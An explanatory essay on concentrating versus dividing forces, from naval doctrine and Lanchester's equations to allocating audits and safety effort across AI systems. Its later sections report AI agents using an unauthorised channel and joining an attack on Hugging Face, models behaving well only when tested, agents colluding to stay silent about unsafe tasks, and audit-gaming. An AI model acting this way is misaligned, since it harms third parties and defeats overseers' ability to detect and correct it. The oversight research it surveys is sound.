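A navy has to protect ports and merchant ships in many places while it waits for a battle, and keeping its squadrons apart conceals where they will gather. Corbett added that a superior fleet that masses may never get its battle, because a weaker enemy can stay in port or send out small squadrons to raid trade. Britain had usually spread its ships widely to prevent such raids, so the enemy had to either do nothing or unite its ships and risk a battle. Britain kept its fleet closer together when it fought the Dutch alone, because they had few ports, while French and Spanish ports were numerous and far apart.

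One of his examples comes from 1782, when a French and Spanish fleet of 40 large warships held the mouth of the Channel. The British admiral Richard Howe had 22 and needed to protect a convoy returning from Jamaica. He slipped past the enemy by night and took his whole fleet west to meet the convoy. The allies searched for him in the wrong direction for a month, the convoy got home, and the allies returned to port for lack of supplies. During the campaign, the navy moved ships between Howe's fleet and the squadron in the North Sea as the danger shifted.

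Critics of dividing a fleet usually cited the campaign of 1666. The English admirals Monk and Rupert were waiting off Kent for the Dutch fleet under De Ruyter when they heard that a French squadron was on its way. Rupert took part of the fleet to Portsmouth to meet it, but the report was false. De Ruyter put to sea, Monk attacked the much larger Dutch fleet, and the English suffered badly for three days until Rupert returned. Corbett replied that a united fleet would have left either Portsmouth or the Thames open to attack. In his view, the admirals were right to divide but should have kept in closer contact, and Monk should have fallen back towards Rupert before fighting.

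This defence of the decision is reasonable, but it also shows how much a divided force depends on good intelligence and on commanders who avoid battle until help arrives. Corbett accepted that risk. He thought it wrong in principle to place a squadron where a stronger enemy could cut it off from the rest.

The Spectator's review of Corbett (1912) objected that land and sea war did not differ in principle, since even a blockade works by neutralizing the enemy's armed force. That may be right about the purpose of naval war, but Corbett's case for dividing a fleet rests on how quickly and secretly its parts can move, which also matters on land.

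### Lanchester's square law

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester put the argument for concentration into equations during the First World War. Let R and G be the numbers of red and green units still fighting, and let r and g be the number of enemies that each red or green unit destroys per day. If every unit can aim at any enemy, each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

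dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives dG/dR = rR/(gG), or gG dG = rR dR. Integrating both sides shows that

rR² − gG²

stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, green reaches zero first and red wins. A side's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, and an army with half as many soldiers needs soldiers four times as effective to match its opponent.

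The *linear law* applies to a series of one-on-one duels, and also to artillery that fires blindly into an area. A blind shot is more likely to hit something if the area contains more targets, so losses depend on both sides' numbers:

dR/dt = −gRG and dG/dt = −rRG.

Here dG/dR = r/g, so rR − gG stays constant, and strength is proportional to numbers instead of their square.

Suppose 100 red units fight 100 equally effective green units, which arrive either together or in two groups of 50. If they arrive in two groups, under the square law the reds have √(100² − 50²), or about 87, units left after defeating the first group and √(100² − 50² − 50²), or about 71, after defeating the second.

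| Law | Reds left after the first 50 | Reds left after the second 50 | Reds left if all 100 greens arrive together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 87 | 71 | 0 |
| Linear | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Fighting a divided enemy one part at a time can reverse the result of a battle under the square law, but it gains nothing under the linear law. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives an example in which red units outnumber green ones two to one, but each green unit is three times as effective. The reds win if they fight together. If the greens can fight one half of the reds and then the other, the greens win with 58% of their force left.

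MacKay also points out that nothing changes if both sides divide in half and fight two identical battles at the same time. Under the square law, division is a disadvantage only when the enemy can concentrate on one part while the others cannot help. The Russian fleet was in that position in 1904.

Suppose the 100 reds face two separate groups of 50 greens and send 60 units against one and 40 against the other. They win the first battle with 33 left and lose the second, leaving 30 greens. If the survivors then meet, the reds win with 14 left. Dividing the reds 75–25 leaves 35 of them, and sending all the reds against one group and then the other leaves 71. The square law thus produces increasing returns, as long as the second group does no harm while it waits.

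A commander also needs room to use the troops he masses. *Targeting, Deployment and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements* (Atkinson, Kress and MacKay, 2021) describes an Israeli battalion of 30 tanks that met about six Syrian tanks on a mountain road in Lebanon in 1982. Only the leading Israeli tank could fire, and the battalion retreated after losing three. If both sides' tanks were equally effective, the paper's equations imply that the Israelis would have lost about 18 tanks to destroy all six. With room for all 30 to fire, they would have lost less than one.

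### Tests on Iwo Jima and the Ardennes

Engel (1954), in *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, tested the square law on the American capture of Iwo Jima in 1945. He had daily figures for American landings and casualties, but for the Japanese he knew only that they started with 21,500 men and had almost none left at the end. He estimated that each Japanese soldier put about 0.054 Americans out of action per day, five times as many as the Japanese each American put out of action. The predicted number of Americans still fighting looked close to the actual number. Samz (1972), in *Some Comments on Engel's "A Verification of Lanchester's Law"*, found that the fit was still close with revised figures.

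*Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law* (Stymfal, 2022) measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for. The square law scored 0.994, but the linear law also scored 0.903, and the *logarithmic law*, under which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers, scored 0.941. These scores are high partly because nobody recorded Japanese numbers day by day. Each law could therefore be fitted with whatever Japanese losses best matched the American figures, as long as the starting and ending totals were right.

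Later researchers had daily figures for both sides in the Ardennes, where Germany attacked the Allies in the winter of 1944–45. Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign*, combined soldiers, tanks, other armoured vehicles and artillery into one weighted measure of strength, and used a more general equation:

dR/dt = −gRᵠGᵖ, where q is the exponent on R and p the exponent on G.

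Swapping the colours in the equation gives green's losses. The square law has p = 1 and q = 0, the linear law has both equal to 1, and the logarithmic law has p = 0 and q = 1. Bracken found that the linear law fitted in all four versions of his model.

Fricker reached a different conclusion in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998). Bracken had used ten days of fighting, while Fricker used the whole campaign and added air sorties. Neither the square nor the linear law fitted this larger dataset, and a side's losses seemed to depend on its own numbers but not the enemy's. In *Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign* (2005), Hung, Yang and colleagues tried to improve the fit by accounting for which side was attacking and when the roles changed. These additions may be realistic, but almost any law fits better with more adjustable parameters.

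### Tests on Kursk and the Battle of Britain

The battle of Kursk, a huge tank battle between Germany and the Soviet Union in 1943, also has daily figures for both sides. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that none of the three laws fitted either battle well or did consistently better than the others. Lucas and Dinges (2004), in *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations*, got better results at Kursk by counting only the units that fought each day. Pincombe and colleagues report the scores from both studies:

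| Data | Square law | Linear law | Logarithmic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ardennes, weighted strength | About 0.3 | About 0.3 | About 0.3 |
| Kursk, weighted strength | About 0.1 | About 0.1 | About 0.1 |
| Kursk, only soldiers in units that fought | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

When Lucas and Dinges divided Kursk into four phases, including the German attack on prepared defences and the later withdrawal, all three laws scored about 0.8. But assuming the average loss rate in each phase did equally well, so the daily troop numbers added almost nothing once the researchers knew the kind of fighting.

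Pincombe and colleagues found that on days when the Soviets at Kursk had more soldiers relative to the Germans, they also tended to have higher losses relative to the Germans, the opposite of what the square law predicts. One possible reason is that commanders send more troops where they expect heavy fighting, which makes large forces look as if they cause their own casualties. Pincombe and colleagues agree that commanders do this but doubt that it explains the whole pattern. They also found that from the fourth day on, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired was unrelated to how many soldiers they had, so troop numbers were a poor measure of how much fire the Soviets faced.

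These problems make it risky to base tactics on the fitted equations. MacKay cites an analysis of many battles that suggested exponents of p = 0.45 and q = 0.75. If those exponents described cause and effect, 100 units that fought 50 and then another 50 would lose, with 12 of the second 50 surviving, and armies would do well to arrive in small groups. More plausibly, large armies were often in the hardest fighting.

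The air war gives no clearer support for concentration. *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain* (Johnson and MacKay, 2011) compared daily sorties with losses from 14 August to 30 October 1940. In the best fit, British losses rose with the number of German sorties to the power 1.2, and German losses rose with that same number to the power 0.9. The number of British sorties did not appear in either equation, although under the square law it should have determined German losses. The ratio of losses did not depend significantly on the ratio of forces. Some British commanders wanted to assemble fighters into "big wings" before attacking. These results give little support for that tactic, but they are a weak test of it because daily totals do not show how many aircraft met in each fight.

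The square law has also performed poorly in other tests. Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, found that it did not adequately fit the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports a negative R² for the square law at Kursk, meaning the law predicted worse than the simple average would have. The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) concludes that Lanchester's equations failed on both the Ardennes and Kursk data.

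The data therefore favour neither law in general. The square law does best at Iwo Jima, where the two laws are hardest to distinguish, and the linear law has a modest advantage in some studies of the Ardennes and Kursk. MacKay thinks the square law needs a continuous melee, while battles with good records are more often a series of small engagements. The square law may still describe some of those engagements, but the data don't justify assuming that doubling an army's numbers quadruples its strength in a campaign.

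Concentration can still be useful even if losses follow the linear law. These studies measure casualties, but a commander may mass troops to break through a line, surround an enemy or take a port, and a concentrated attack can achieve those aims.

### Holding a reserve

A mobile reserve is a third response to uncertainty, alongside splitting and randomised concentration. The defender holds units back until it sees where the attack comes, then concentrates them there. The reserve doesn't need to be secret, because the attacker has to move first, but it has to arrive in time. During the German breakthrough in France in 1940, Churchill asked the French command where its strategic reserve was and learned that there was none. MacKay tells the story to show what Lanchester's equations leave out.

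Suppose a defender has 12 units and an attacker could land in any of three places. The attacker lands with three units and adds three more each day.

| Defender's plan | When the main battle takes place | Defenders | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four units at each place | At the landing | 4 | 3 |
| All 12 in a central reserve | After one day | 12 | 6 |
| All 12 in a central reserve | After two days | 12 | 9 |
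| All 12 in a central reserve | After four days | 12 | 15 |
| Two units at each place and six in reserve | After two days | 8 at most | 9 |

A reserve that arrives within two days gives the defender better odds than stationing four units at each place, and one that takes longer gives worse odds. In general, with n equally likely landing places, the reserve is better if it arrives before the attacker's force has grown to n times its initial size. More landing places therefore favour a reserve, while slow roads and a fast-growing attack favour troops near the coast. The compromise in the last row does worse than either pure plan if the reserve takes two days.

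Keeping troops out of the fighting also weakens a force. Atkinson and colleagues consider a force that fights under the square law with half its units and uses the rest only to replace losses. Their equations imply that 100 such units are about as effective as 87 that all fight from the start. A commander who already has more troops than he can deploy may gain more from a wider road, which lets more of them fight at once, than from a larger reserve.

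### The German dispute over Normandy

German commanders argued in early 1944 over whether to concentrate their forces or spread them out. They expected an Allied invasion of France but did not know where it would come. The Pas-de-Calais was closest to England, and an Allied deception campaign encouraged them to expect the main landing there.

Gerd von Rundstedt, the commander in the west, and Leo Geyr von Schweppenburg, who led the armoured forces there, wanted a central mobile reserve that would wait inland until it was clear where the main landing was, then counterattack in strength. They also wanted to keep their tanks away from naval guns, which had helped stop German counterattacks at Salerno in Italy in 1943. Erwin Rommel, who commanded the army group on the Channel coast, wanted the armour near the beaches. He had seen in North Africa what Allied aircraft could do to troops on the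 move, and he expected them to stop a distant reserve from arriving in time.

Both sides reasoned correctly from different estimates of how fast the tanks could move. Hitler settled the dispute by splitting up the ten armoured and motorized divisions in the west. He gave three to Rommel and three to the army group in southern France, and held the other four in a reserve that could not move without permission from his headquarters.

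When the Allies landed on 6 June, only one armoured division, the 21st Panzer near Caen, was close enough to counterattack that day. Some of its troops reached the sea between two of the landing beaches but soon withdrew. Rundstedt's headquarters asked for two of the reserve divisions before dawn but did not get permission to use them until the afternoon. The first began to fight on 7 June, and the second arrived a day or two later after air attacks on its columns.

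The timing of the Allied build-up supports part of Rommel's argument. The force ashore grew from nothing at midnight to about 156,000 men by the end of the first day, then took about five days to double. Tanks near the beaches could have met a much smaller force in the first hours. After that, judging by numbers alone, a reserve could have taken several days to arrive without being hopelessly outnumbered.

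But the reserve had to arrive together, and the Allies worked to prevent that. They had bombed railways and bridges for months before the landing, and their aircraft made daytime movement dangerous. German divisions reached Normandy one at a time and had to hold the front line instead of massing for an attack. On 10 June, Allied aircraft bombed Geyr's headquarters and killed much of his staff while he was preparing a counterattack. Fear of a second landing also kept German troops in the Pas-de-Calais for weeks. A reserve's speed depended on permission and information as well as roads, and the enemy could interfere with nearly all of these.

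Rommel was right about how hard it would be to move tanks, but that does not prove his plan would have worked. His own three divisions were far apart, with only one near the beaches. With more tanks, he would still have had to guess where to put them, and even if he guessed correctly, naval guns could have hit them.

### What victories can prove

Normandy is famous because the landing succeeded, and most other evidence about concentration also comes from cases picked for their outcomes. Mahan could cite Tsushima, and Corbett could cite Howe's escape in 1782. Neither counted how often commanders won after massing or dividing their forces, and each could find good examples in centuries of wars.

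The phrase "decisive point" makes the doctrine even harder to test. When a general masses his army, historians can say that he chose the decisive point if he wins and the wrong point if he loses. The advice fits either result, so it is little help to a general who has to choose before the battle.

Differences in army size also confuse the comparison. An army with more troops can usually mass a larger force while still guarding its other fronts. If it wins, observers may credit concentration for a victory that came partly from its greater numbers. If a weak army has to divide to protect its supplies and then loses, they may blame the division and overlook the army's weakness.

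Battles that never happened are missing from the record too. Corbett thought that De Ruyter would probably have stayed in port in 1666 if the English fleet had remained together. Rupert's critics would then have had no disaster to blame on dividing the fleet.

The casualty studies avoid some of these problems because researchers can calculate the fit without deciding who deserved to win. But detailed figures for both sides exist for only a few battles, mostly from the 1940s. Researchers also have to decide how many soldiers a tank is worth, whether to count support troops and which days to include, and the results for the Ardennes and Kursk changed with those choices. To test concentration more fairly, researchers would list campaigns before looking at their outcomes, record what each commander knew and where his troops were, and compare commanders who massed their troops with those who divided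 them at similar total strength.

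## Dividing oversight effort across AI systems and risks

AI companies now run far more automated work than people can check. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they were not supposed to have. Reading them all at one item a minute would have taken a reviewer about 146 eight-hour days. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its agents until four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

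Expert testers, evaluation runs and computing time for automated monitors are limited too. The fronts are the AI systems, the fields where people use them and the ways they can fail.

### Accidents, attackers and models that expect review

Accidental failures, such as a wrong drug dose in a medical answer, do not shift to other areas when one is reviewed. The rule of equal marginal gains therefore applies, and the next hour of review should go wherever it prevents the most expected harm. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach to measuring an agent's performance, adding a few tests in situations that the agent will often meet but that existing logs rarely cover. In experiments, this gave better estimates than the logs alone or other ways of choosing tests.

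Human attackers look for whatever the reviewers missed, so a security game fits them better. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who invests first and an attacker who responds, and shows how to divide the investment and deter attacks at the lowest cost.

A model may also behave well only when it recognises a test, so reviewers have to divide their time between staged tests and samples of ordinary use. Suppose they check a random 5% of an agent's real jobs. If the agent cannot tell which jobs they will check, they have a 99% chance of catching it at least once when it misbehaves in 100 jobs, but only a 5% chance of catching a single disastrous act. If it can tell which jobs they will check, it can avoid detection in both cases.

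Such a model is like an attacker with an informant, so hiding the checks matters more than calculating the best odds for each one. But a model may not weigh the risk of detection as a human attacker would. Detection changes its behaviour only if developers use the result to retrain or restrict it.

### Oversight as a security game

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using security games at three stages of an AI system's life. Milind Tambe, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the patrol schedules at Los Angeles airport.

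The first stage is training, when developers often use people's ratings of a model's answers. A malicious rater can submit false ratings, and Kim, Choo and colleagues cite research in which corrupting 1–5% of the ratings noticeably changed a model's answers. They propose that auditors recheck the most influential ratings, and those from the most suspicious raters, more often than others, but with enough randomness that an attacker can't predict which ratings will go unchecked.

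Before releasing a model, an organisation has to divide its reviewers among fields such as coding, medicine and law. Coding errors may be common but mostly minor, while medical errors may be rarer and more harmful. The game sets how much effort each field gets, and the reviewers then decide how to test the model in that field.

After release, the most reliable model may be the scarce resource. A company that cannot afford to use it for every task must give some tasks to weaker models, and attackers will look for those tasks. Choosing which model handles each task is therefore like choosing which terminals to guard at an airport.

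The proposal contains no experiments. It relies partly on the record of security games in policing and transport, including an estimate that they saved the US government more than $100 million. However, attacks are too rare to measure how many were prevented by the schedules based on these games.

### Five weeks of review and three fields

An invented example shows how much the choice of model matters. A company has five weeks of reviewers' time to test an AI model before release. In each week they spend on a field, the reviewers find and fix half of its remaining weaknesses.

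| Field | Harm from one failure | Accidental failures expected without review | Total accidental harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 | 32 | 32 |
| Medicine | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Law | 4 | 1 | 4 |

An attacker makes one attempt, in the field where the harm multiplied by the chance of success is highest. An attack on an unreviewed field always succeeds, and each week of review halves the chance of success.

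| Weeks on coding, medicine and law | Expected harm from accidents | Expected harm from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | 12 | 4 |
| 0, 3, 2 | 35 | 1 |
| 1⅔ each | 16.4 | 2.5 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 14 | 2 |

The top row is best against accidents because coding has many small failures to prevent. The second row is best against the attacker, who ignores coding because one failure there does little harm. Compared with the top row, the bottom row is nearly as good against accidents and halves the harm from an attack.

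Kim, Choo and colleagues suggest that the attacker in their game could also stand for uncertainty about where failures will occur. In the example, however, a company that planned for accidents as if an attacker chose where they happened would leave coding untested and suffer almost three times as much accidental harm as necessary. The worst-case approach makes more sense if the company has no idea how often each kind of failure happens.

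### Unknown payoffs and rare harms

The company in the example knows how harmful each failure would be, but Kim, Choo and colleagues regard estimating such payoffs as one of the main difficulties. To value a check on a training example, an auditor has to estimate how much that example changes the model's behaviour. Noisy data, colluding raters and changes in the dataset make this harder.

Moderate errors in estimating harm may not matter much. If a medical failure did 16 units of harm instead of 8, the best plan against the attacker would move only half a week from law to medicine. But if it did 800 units, all five weeks should go to medicine, whether the threat came from accidents or an attacker.

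Reviewers are most likely to misjudge harms that are rare and severe. A tester needs about 30,000 random trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses. Kim, Choo and colleagues therefore want allocations to reflect the worst outcomes rather than the average error rate, but they do not say how to estimate those outcomes.

A doctor, a weaker AI model and an automated test may each catch errors that the others miss, so an hour of review by one is not interchangeable with an hour by another. Some failures arise only when an AI system combines several steps that are harmless individually, so a list of separate targets leaves these failures out.

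### When the audit schedule leaks

Attackers may learn part of an audit policy, such as which raters auditors tend to recheck. Kim, Choo and colleagues recommend planning for an attacker who knows the odds of each audit, since a policy that withstands that attacker should also work against one who knows less. This does not protect against an attacker who learns the result of the random draw that selects the audits.

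Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated audits whose dates were either known to the firm or kept private. The simulation resembles the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after release. A firm reports a measure of its system's behaviour in 12 rounds, and an auditor checks four rounds chosen at random. If the firm knows which rounds will be checked, it can report honestly in those and exaggerate by five percentage points in the other eight without ever being caught. When the auditor kept the dates private, it caught the exaggeration in all 30 simulated runs, whether the firm exaggerated every time or tried to guess the dates.

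Frequent checks can still fail if each one is too weak. A firm that bases its report on 100 people instead of 1,000 widens the margin of error from about 3 points to 10. The auditor then cannot distinguish a five-point exaggeration from chance, even by checking every round. Requiring at least 500 people per report solved this in the simulation, though the rule would also flag honest firms with fewer people to report on. The simulated firms followed fixed rules that Burnat and Davidson did not fit to the behaviour of real companies.

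### How many audits make honesty pay

Audits can also reduce the number of violations. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, analyse people who may lie to obtain benefits or credit. The same model could describe developers who claim a safety grade for their systems. Each claimant belongs to a private category, and higher categories pay more. If the auditor checks a claim to category k with probability pₖ, a false claim is worth

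payment(k) − pₖ × penalty(k).

In one example, half the claimants belong to a category that pays 1 and half to a category that pays 2. The penalty for falsely claiming the higher category is 4. If the auditor checks a fraction p of the high claims, someone in the lower category can expect 2 − 4p from lying and gets 1 from being honest. Everyone in the lower category therefore lies if the auditor checks less than a quarter of the high claims, and nobody does if it checks more.

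If all 1,000 claimants claim the higher category, the auditor needs just over 250 checks to end the lying. Once everyone is honest, only 500 claim it, and just over 125 checks are enough. An auditor with 200 checks could therefore keep claimants honest if they already were, but could not stop the lying if they all claimed the higher category.

Das and colleagues prove that below such a threshold, universal lying can persist under any policy the auditor has the resources to carry out. The auditor's best policy is then to use every check on claims to the highest category. Above the threshold, they give an efficient method for finding the best policy, provided that penalties do not grow proportionally faster than payments. The paper reports no experiment, and its results assume that an audit always exposes a lie.

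### Choosing audits one at a time

When two audits may reveal the same problem, an auditor has to judge their combined value. A *greedy* rule chooses one audit at a time, adding the one that helps most given those already chosen. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to organisations that train a shared model without pooling their data.

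Suppose audit A would reveal problems 1, 2, 3 and 4, audit B would reveal 1, 2 and 5, and audit C would reveal 3, 4 and 6. With a budget of two audits, the greedy rule picks A and then either B or C, revealing five problems. Choosing B and C would reveal all six.

If extra audits never do harm and their returns diminish, the greedy rule achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the greatest possible benefit. With a budget of B audits, each choice closes at least 1/B of the remaining gap to the best set. If the budget is ten audits, at most 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the original gap is left after the last choice.

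This guarantee applies to the benefit the auditor predicts, so it doesn't protect against bad predictions. It also fails when returns increase. In the benefits example, the first 250 checks would not stop anyone from lying, so an auditor who considered only the benefit of the next check might never start checking.

Kim, Choi and colleagues tested how well random audits measured the harm done by participants who cheated to improve a public score. Auditing half the participants instead of a tenth reduced the typical sampling error in the estimated loss from 2.2 percentage points to 0.6. The study did not test the greedy rule.

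### Giving the auditor a reason to look

When the auditor is also an AI system in training, the developer's rewards affect how often it checks. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a solver can give good or bad answers, and an auditor can check them at a cost. Let g be the solver's gain from a bad answer and s the gap between its reward for a good answer and its punishment for a bad one that the auditor catches. The auditor earns c for a catch, pays a for each check and loses a further f for checking a good answer. Neither side gains by changing its behaviour when

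chance of a check = g/s and share of good answers = (c − a)/(c + f).

With invented values of g = 1, s = 4, c = 8, a = 1 and f = 2, the auditor checks 25% of answers and 70% of all answers are good. Doubling the punishment s halves the share of answers checked to 12.5%, but the share of good answers stays at 70%. Harsher punishment makes cheating less attractive, so the auditor can check less often until cheating is as attractive as before. Raising c, the auditor's reward for a catch, from 8 to 18 would increase the share of good answers to 85%.

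Agarwal and colleagues point out that two learning systems may not settle at this balance. They therefore let a controller switch among eight sets of rewards while training two copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. One copy, the solver, wrote programs or declined to answer, and the other tried to write tests to expose bugs in them. The share of problems for which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%, but stayed at about 60% when the rewards were fixed.

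On 400 problems from another benchmark, the solver submitted wrong programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% for a solver trained with a fixed right-or-wrong reward. But the first solver declined to answer more often and solved fewer problems overall. The experiment used one training run per method and tasks that a computer can check with little computation, so it provides little evidence about fields such as medicine or law.

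### The same audit budget in different places

Agents that see one another's work could report unsafe tasks to people, but their training may discourage them from doing so. Casheekar and Tangirala study a model in which several agents witness each task, and any of them can stop it by reporting it. The whole team earns a reward for finished tasks, safe or unsafe, so when one agent reports a task, every agent loses the reward for it. An auditor checks some agents at random and penalizes those that did not report unsafe work.

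Suppose all the agents share one probability p of staying silent but decide independently, and each task has k witnesses. If all the tasks together are worth B and the expected fines for universal silence are D, the team's expected reward is

Bpᵏ − Dp.

With B = 1, D = 1.5 and k = 4, universal silence earns −0.5 and universal reporting earns 0, so reporting is better. But if a silent team lowers p slightly, to 0.99, its reward falls to about −0.52, because each task has four chances of a report. The team loses almost 4% of its task rewards and avoids only 1% of its fines. Training that follows small improvements will therefore push the team back to silence. To prevent this, the expected fines have to exceed kB, or 4, even though reporting is the better policy whenever they exceed 1.

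An auditor can get witnesses to report using fewer resources if the witnesses of each task are separated into groups that learn different policies. The auditor first concentrates on one group, until the fines that group faces exceed anything it could gain by staying silent. Once that group reports, the tasks it witnesses are stopped, so the other groups have less to gain from silence. The auditor can then deter the next group with smaller fines. Casheekar and Tangirala prove that auditing groups in this way leads to universal reporting under an idealised form of training.

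The researchers compared placements on 24 simulated networks, each with 64 agents and 128 tasks. The agents were small neural networks that had already learned to stay silent. Every placement had the same cost and the same total expected fines, and they ran each placement 192 times.

| Placement of audits | Unsafe tasks completed | Runs with full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Enough on each group in turn | 57% | 22 |
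| Strongest deterrent against any coalition of silent agents | 99.6% | 0 |
| Equal chance for every agent | 99.98% | 0 |

A run counted as a full recovery if the team completed less than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of legitimate ones. Even the best placement rarely achieved this. Placement mattered most when audits were scarce. With four times the budget, the top two placements no longer differed clearly. In an earlier set of runs with eight times the budget, giving every agent an equal chance of being audited brought full recovery in 41 of 48 runs, compared with 44 for the group-by-group placement.

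The auditor in these simulations knows which tasks are unsafe and usually knows which agents witness them. When Casheekar and Tangirala gave the auditor wrong information about the witnesses for 10% of tasks, the share of unsafe tasks completed rose from 51% to 66%. They also found that changing how the agents decided whether to report could help more than moving the audits. When one random draw decided for the whole team, all 48 runs recovered at the original budget, compared with none when the agents decided separately.

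### Uniform, risk-weighted and random audits

Uniform coverage is easiest to defend when the auditor cannot rank the risks, or when one failure anywhere would ruin the whole system. In the three-field example, it does moderately well against both accidents and the attacker. It does badly when auditing a front has no effect below some minimum amount, as in the simulations of silent agents.

Risk-weighted coverage depends on good risk estimates and on failures not moving in response to the checks. *BRA-Audit* (2026) applies this approach to teams of language-model agents that pass information to one another. It places checks at steps that influence much of the later work and on agents that have gone unchecked for many rounds. Checking those agents limits how long an auditor relies on old evidence. But an attacker who can work out how steps are ranked may use the lowest-ranked ones.

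Random audits suit agents or attackers who respond to the audit schedule, as long as the selection stays secret. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes a scheduler that favours audits with the most benefit for their cost but randomises which claims it checks. An announced audit can still deter cheating on the work it covers, as it did in Burnat and Davidson's simulation, but it leaves the rest unprotected, which may be most of the work. The paper therefore overstates the problem when it equates predictable audits with no audits for an agent that games the system.

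A few random audits are also useful against accidents, because they can reveal errors in the auditors' estimates of risk. If auditors test only the fields they consider dangerous, they may never learn that another field has become more dangerous. A security game combines risk weighting with randomness.

Almost all the evidence for these methods comes from proofs, simulations and small trained models. Casheekar and Tangirala describe one episode with 100 more capable agents, which worked together to prove mathematical conjectures. Some agents complained about fraudulent proofs, but nobody monitored the complaint channel during the run, and the fraud continued. A reviewer might have done better to spend the first hour reading those complaints than checking proofs at random.

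A company with many similar agent teams could test audit schedules the way the police in Rajasthan tested checkpoints, with a lottery that assigns fixed audits to some teams and random audits to others. It would also need to review a sample of every team's work separately, with the same thoroughness for each team, because the number of violations the audits caught would be as poor a guide as arrests were in Rajasthan.

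## Dividing compute and research funds across AI risks

AI companies and funders decide how much computing power (*compute*), researcher time and grant money to spend on making AI safer, and how to divide these resources among several fronts. One front is *misuse*, as when someone uses a model to plan a cyberattack. Another is *misaligned behaviour*, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Companies also have to protect their models from theft, and governments can invest in *societal resilience*, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. Several technical approaches may compete for money within each front.

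Compute is easier to move between risks than expertise is. A company can switch chips from one job to another within a day, but an expert on the internal workings of AI models cannot become an expert on disease outbreaks in a month.

### Separate risks and successive safeguards

A company needs protection against every serious risk, as in a weakest-link system, because eliminating misuse would still leave the risk of misaligned behaviour. But if misuse causes a catastrophe only when two safeguards both fail, making either one perfect removes that risk. So the company could in principle rely on one excellent safeguard against each risk.

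No AI safeguard is reliable enough to use alone, so companies use several in series, an approach called *defence in depth*. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows that the benefit depends on how correlated the safeguards' failures are. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together 10% of the time, which is no better than using one.

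Most real safeguards probably fall between these extremes. Suppose each still fails 10% of the time overall, but 1% of the time something happens that defeats all of them at once. Otherwise they fail independently. With n safeguards, the chance that all fail is

c + (1 − c)rⁿ,

where c is the chance of the shared cause (1%) and r is each safeguard's failure rate without it (about 9.1%).

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 1% shared cause | All fail, if perfectly correlated |
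|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1% | 10% |

Because of the shared cause, all ten safeguards are 100 million times as likely to fail together as they would be if they were independent, even though the correlation between any two is only 0.09. Someone who tested the safeguards in pairs could easily miss such a weak correlation. Once a company has two or three safeguards, it would do better to make the shared cause less likely than to add another safeguard. Theft is one such cause, because a thief can run a stolen model without the company's filters and monitors.

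A weak safeguard can also reduce risk more than a strong one if it fails for different reasons than the existing safeguard. Suppose the existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first does too, reduces the overall failure rate to 5%. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, reduces it to 3%. Dung and Mai conclude that research money should often go to techniques that fail for different reasons than the others, even if they fail more often.

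### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended, and asked which of seven conditions might defeat each one:

- **Cost:** the technique is so expensive, or weakens the system so much, that developers will not use it.
- **Capability:** AI systems become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** systems learn early in training to pretend to share their developers' aims.
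- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check one another cooperate against their overseers.
- **Spreading misbehaviour:** training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- **Hard checking:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalisation:** a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

| Technique | How it is supposed to work | Conditions that do not defeat it, according to the paper's summary table |
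|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they rate highly | Cost, collusion |
| Learning from AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers using written principles | Cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which learns to do better than its supervisor | Cost |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides, and a person picks the winner | Deception (cost unclear) |
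| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the activity inside a model that goes with traits such as dishonesty | All except deception and generalisation |
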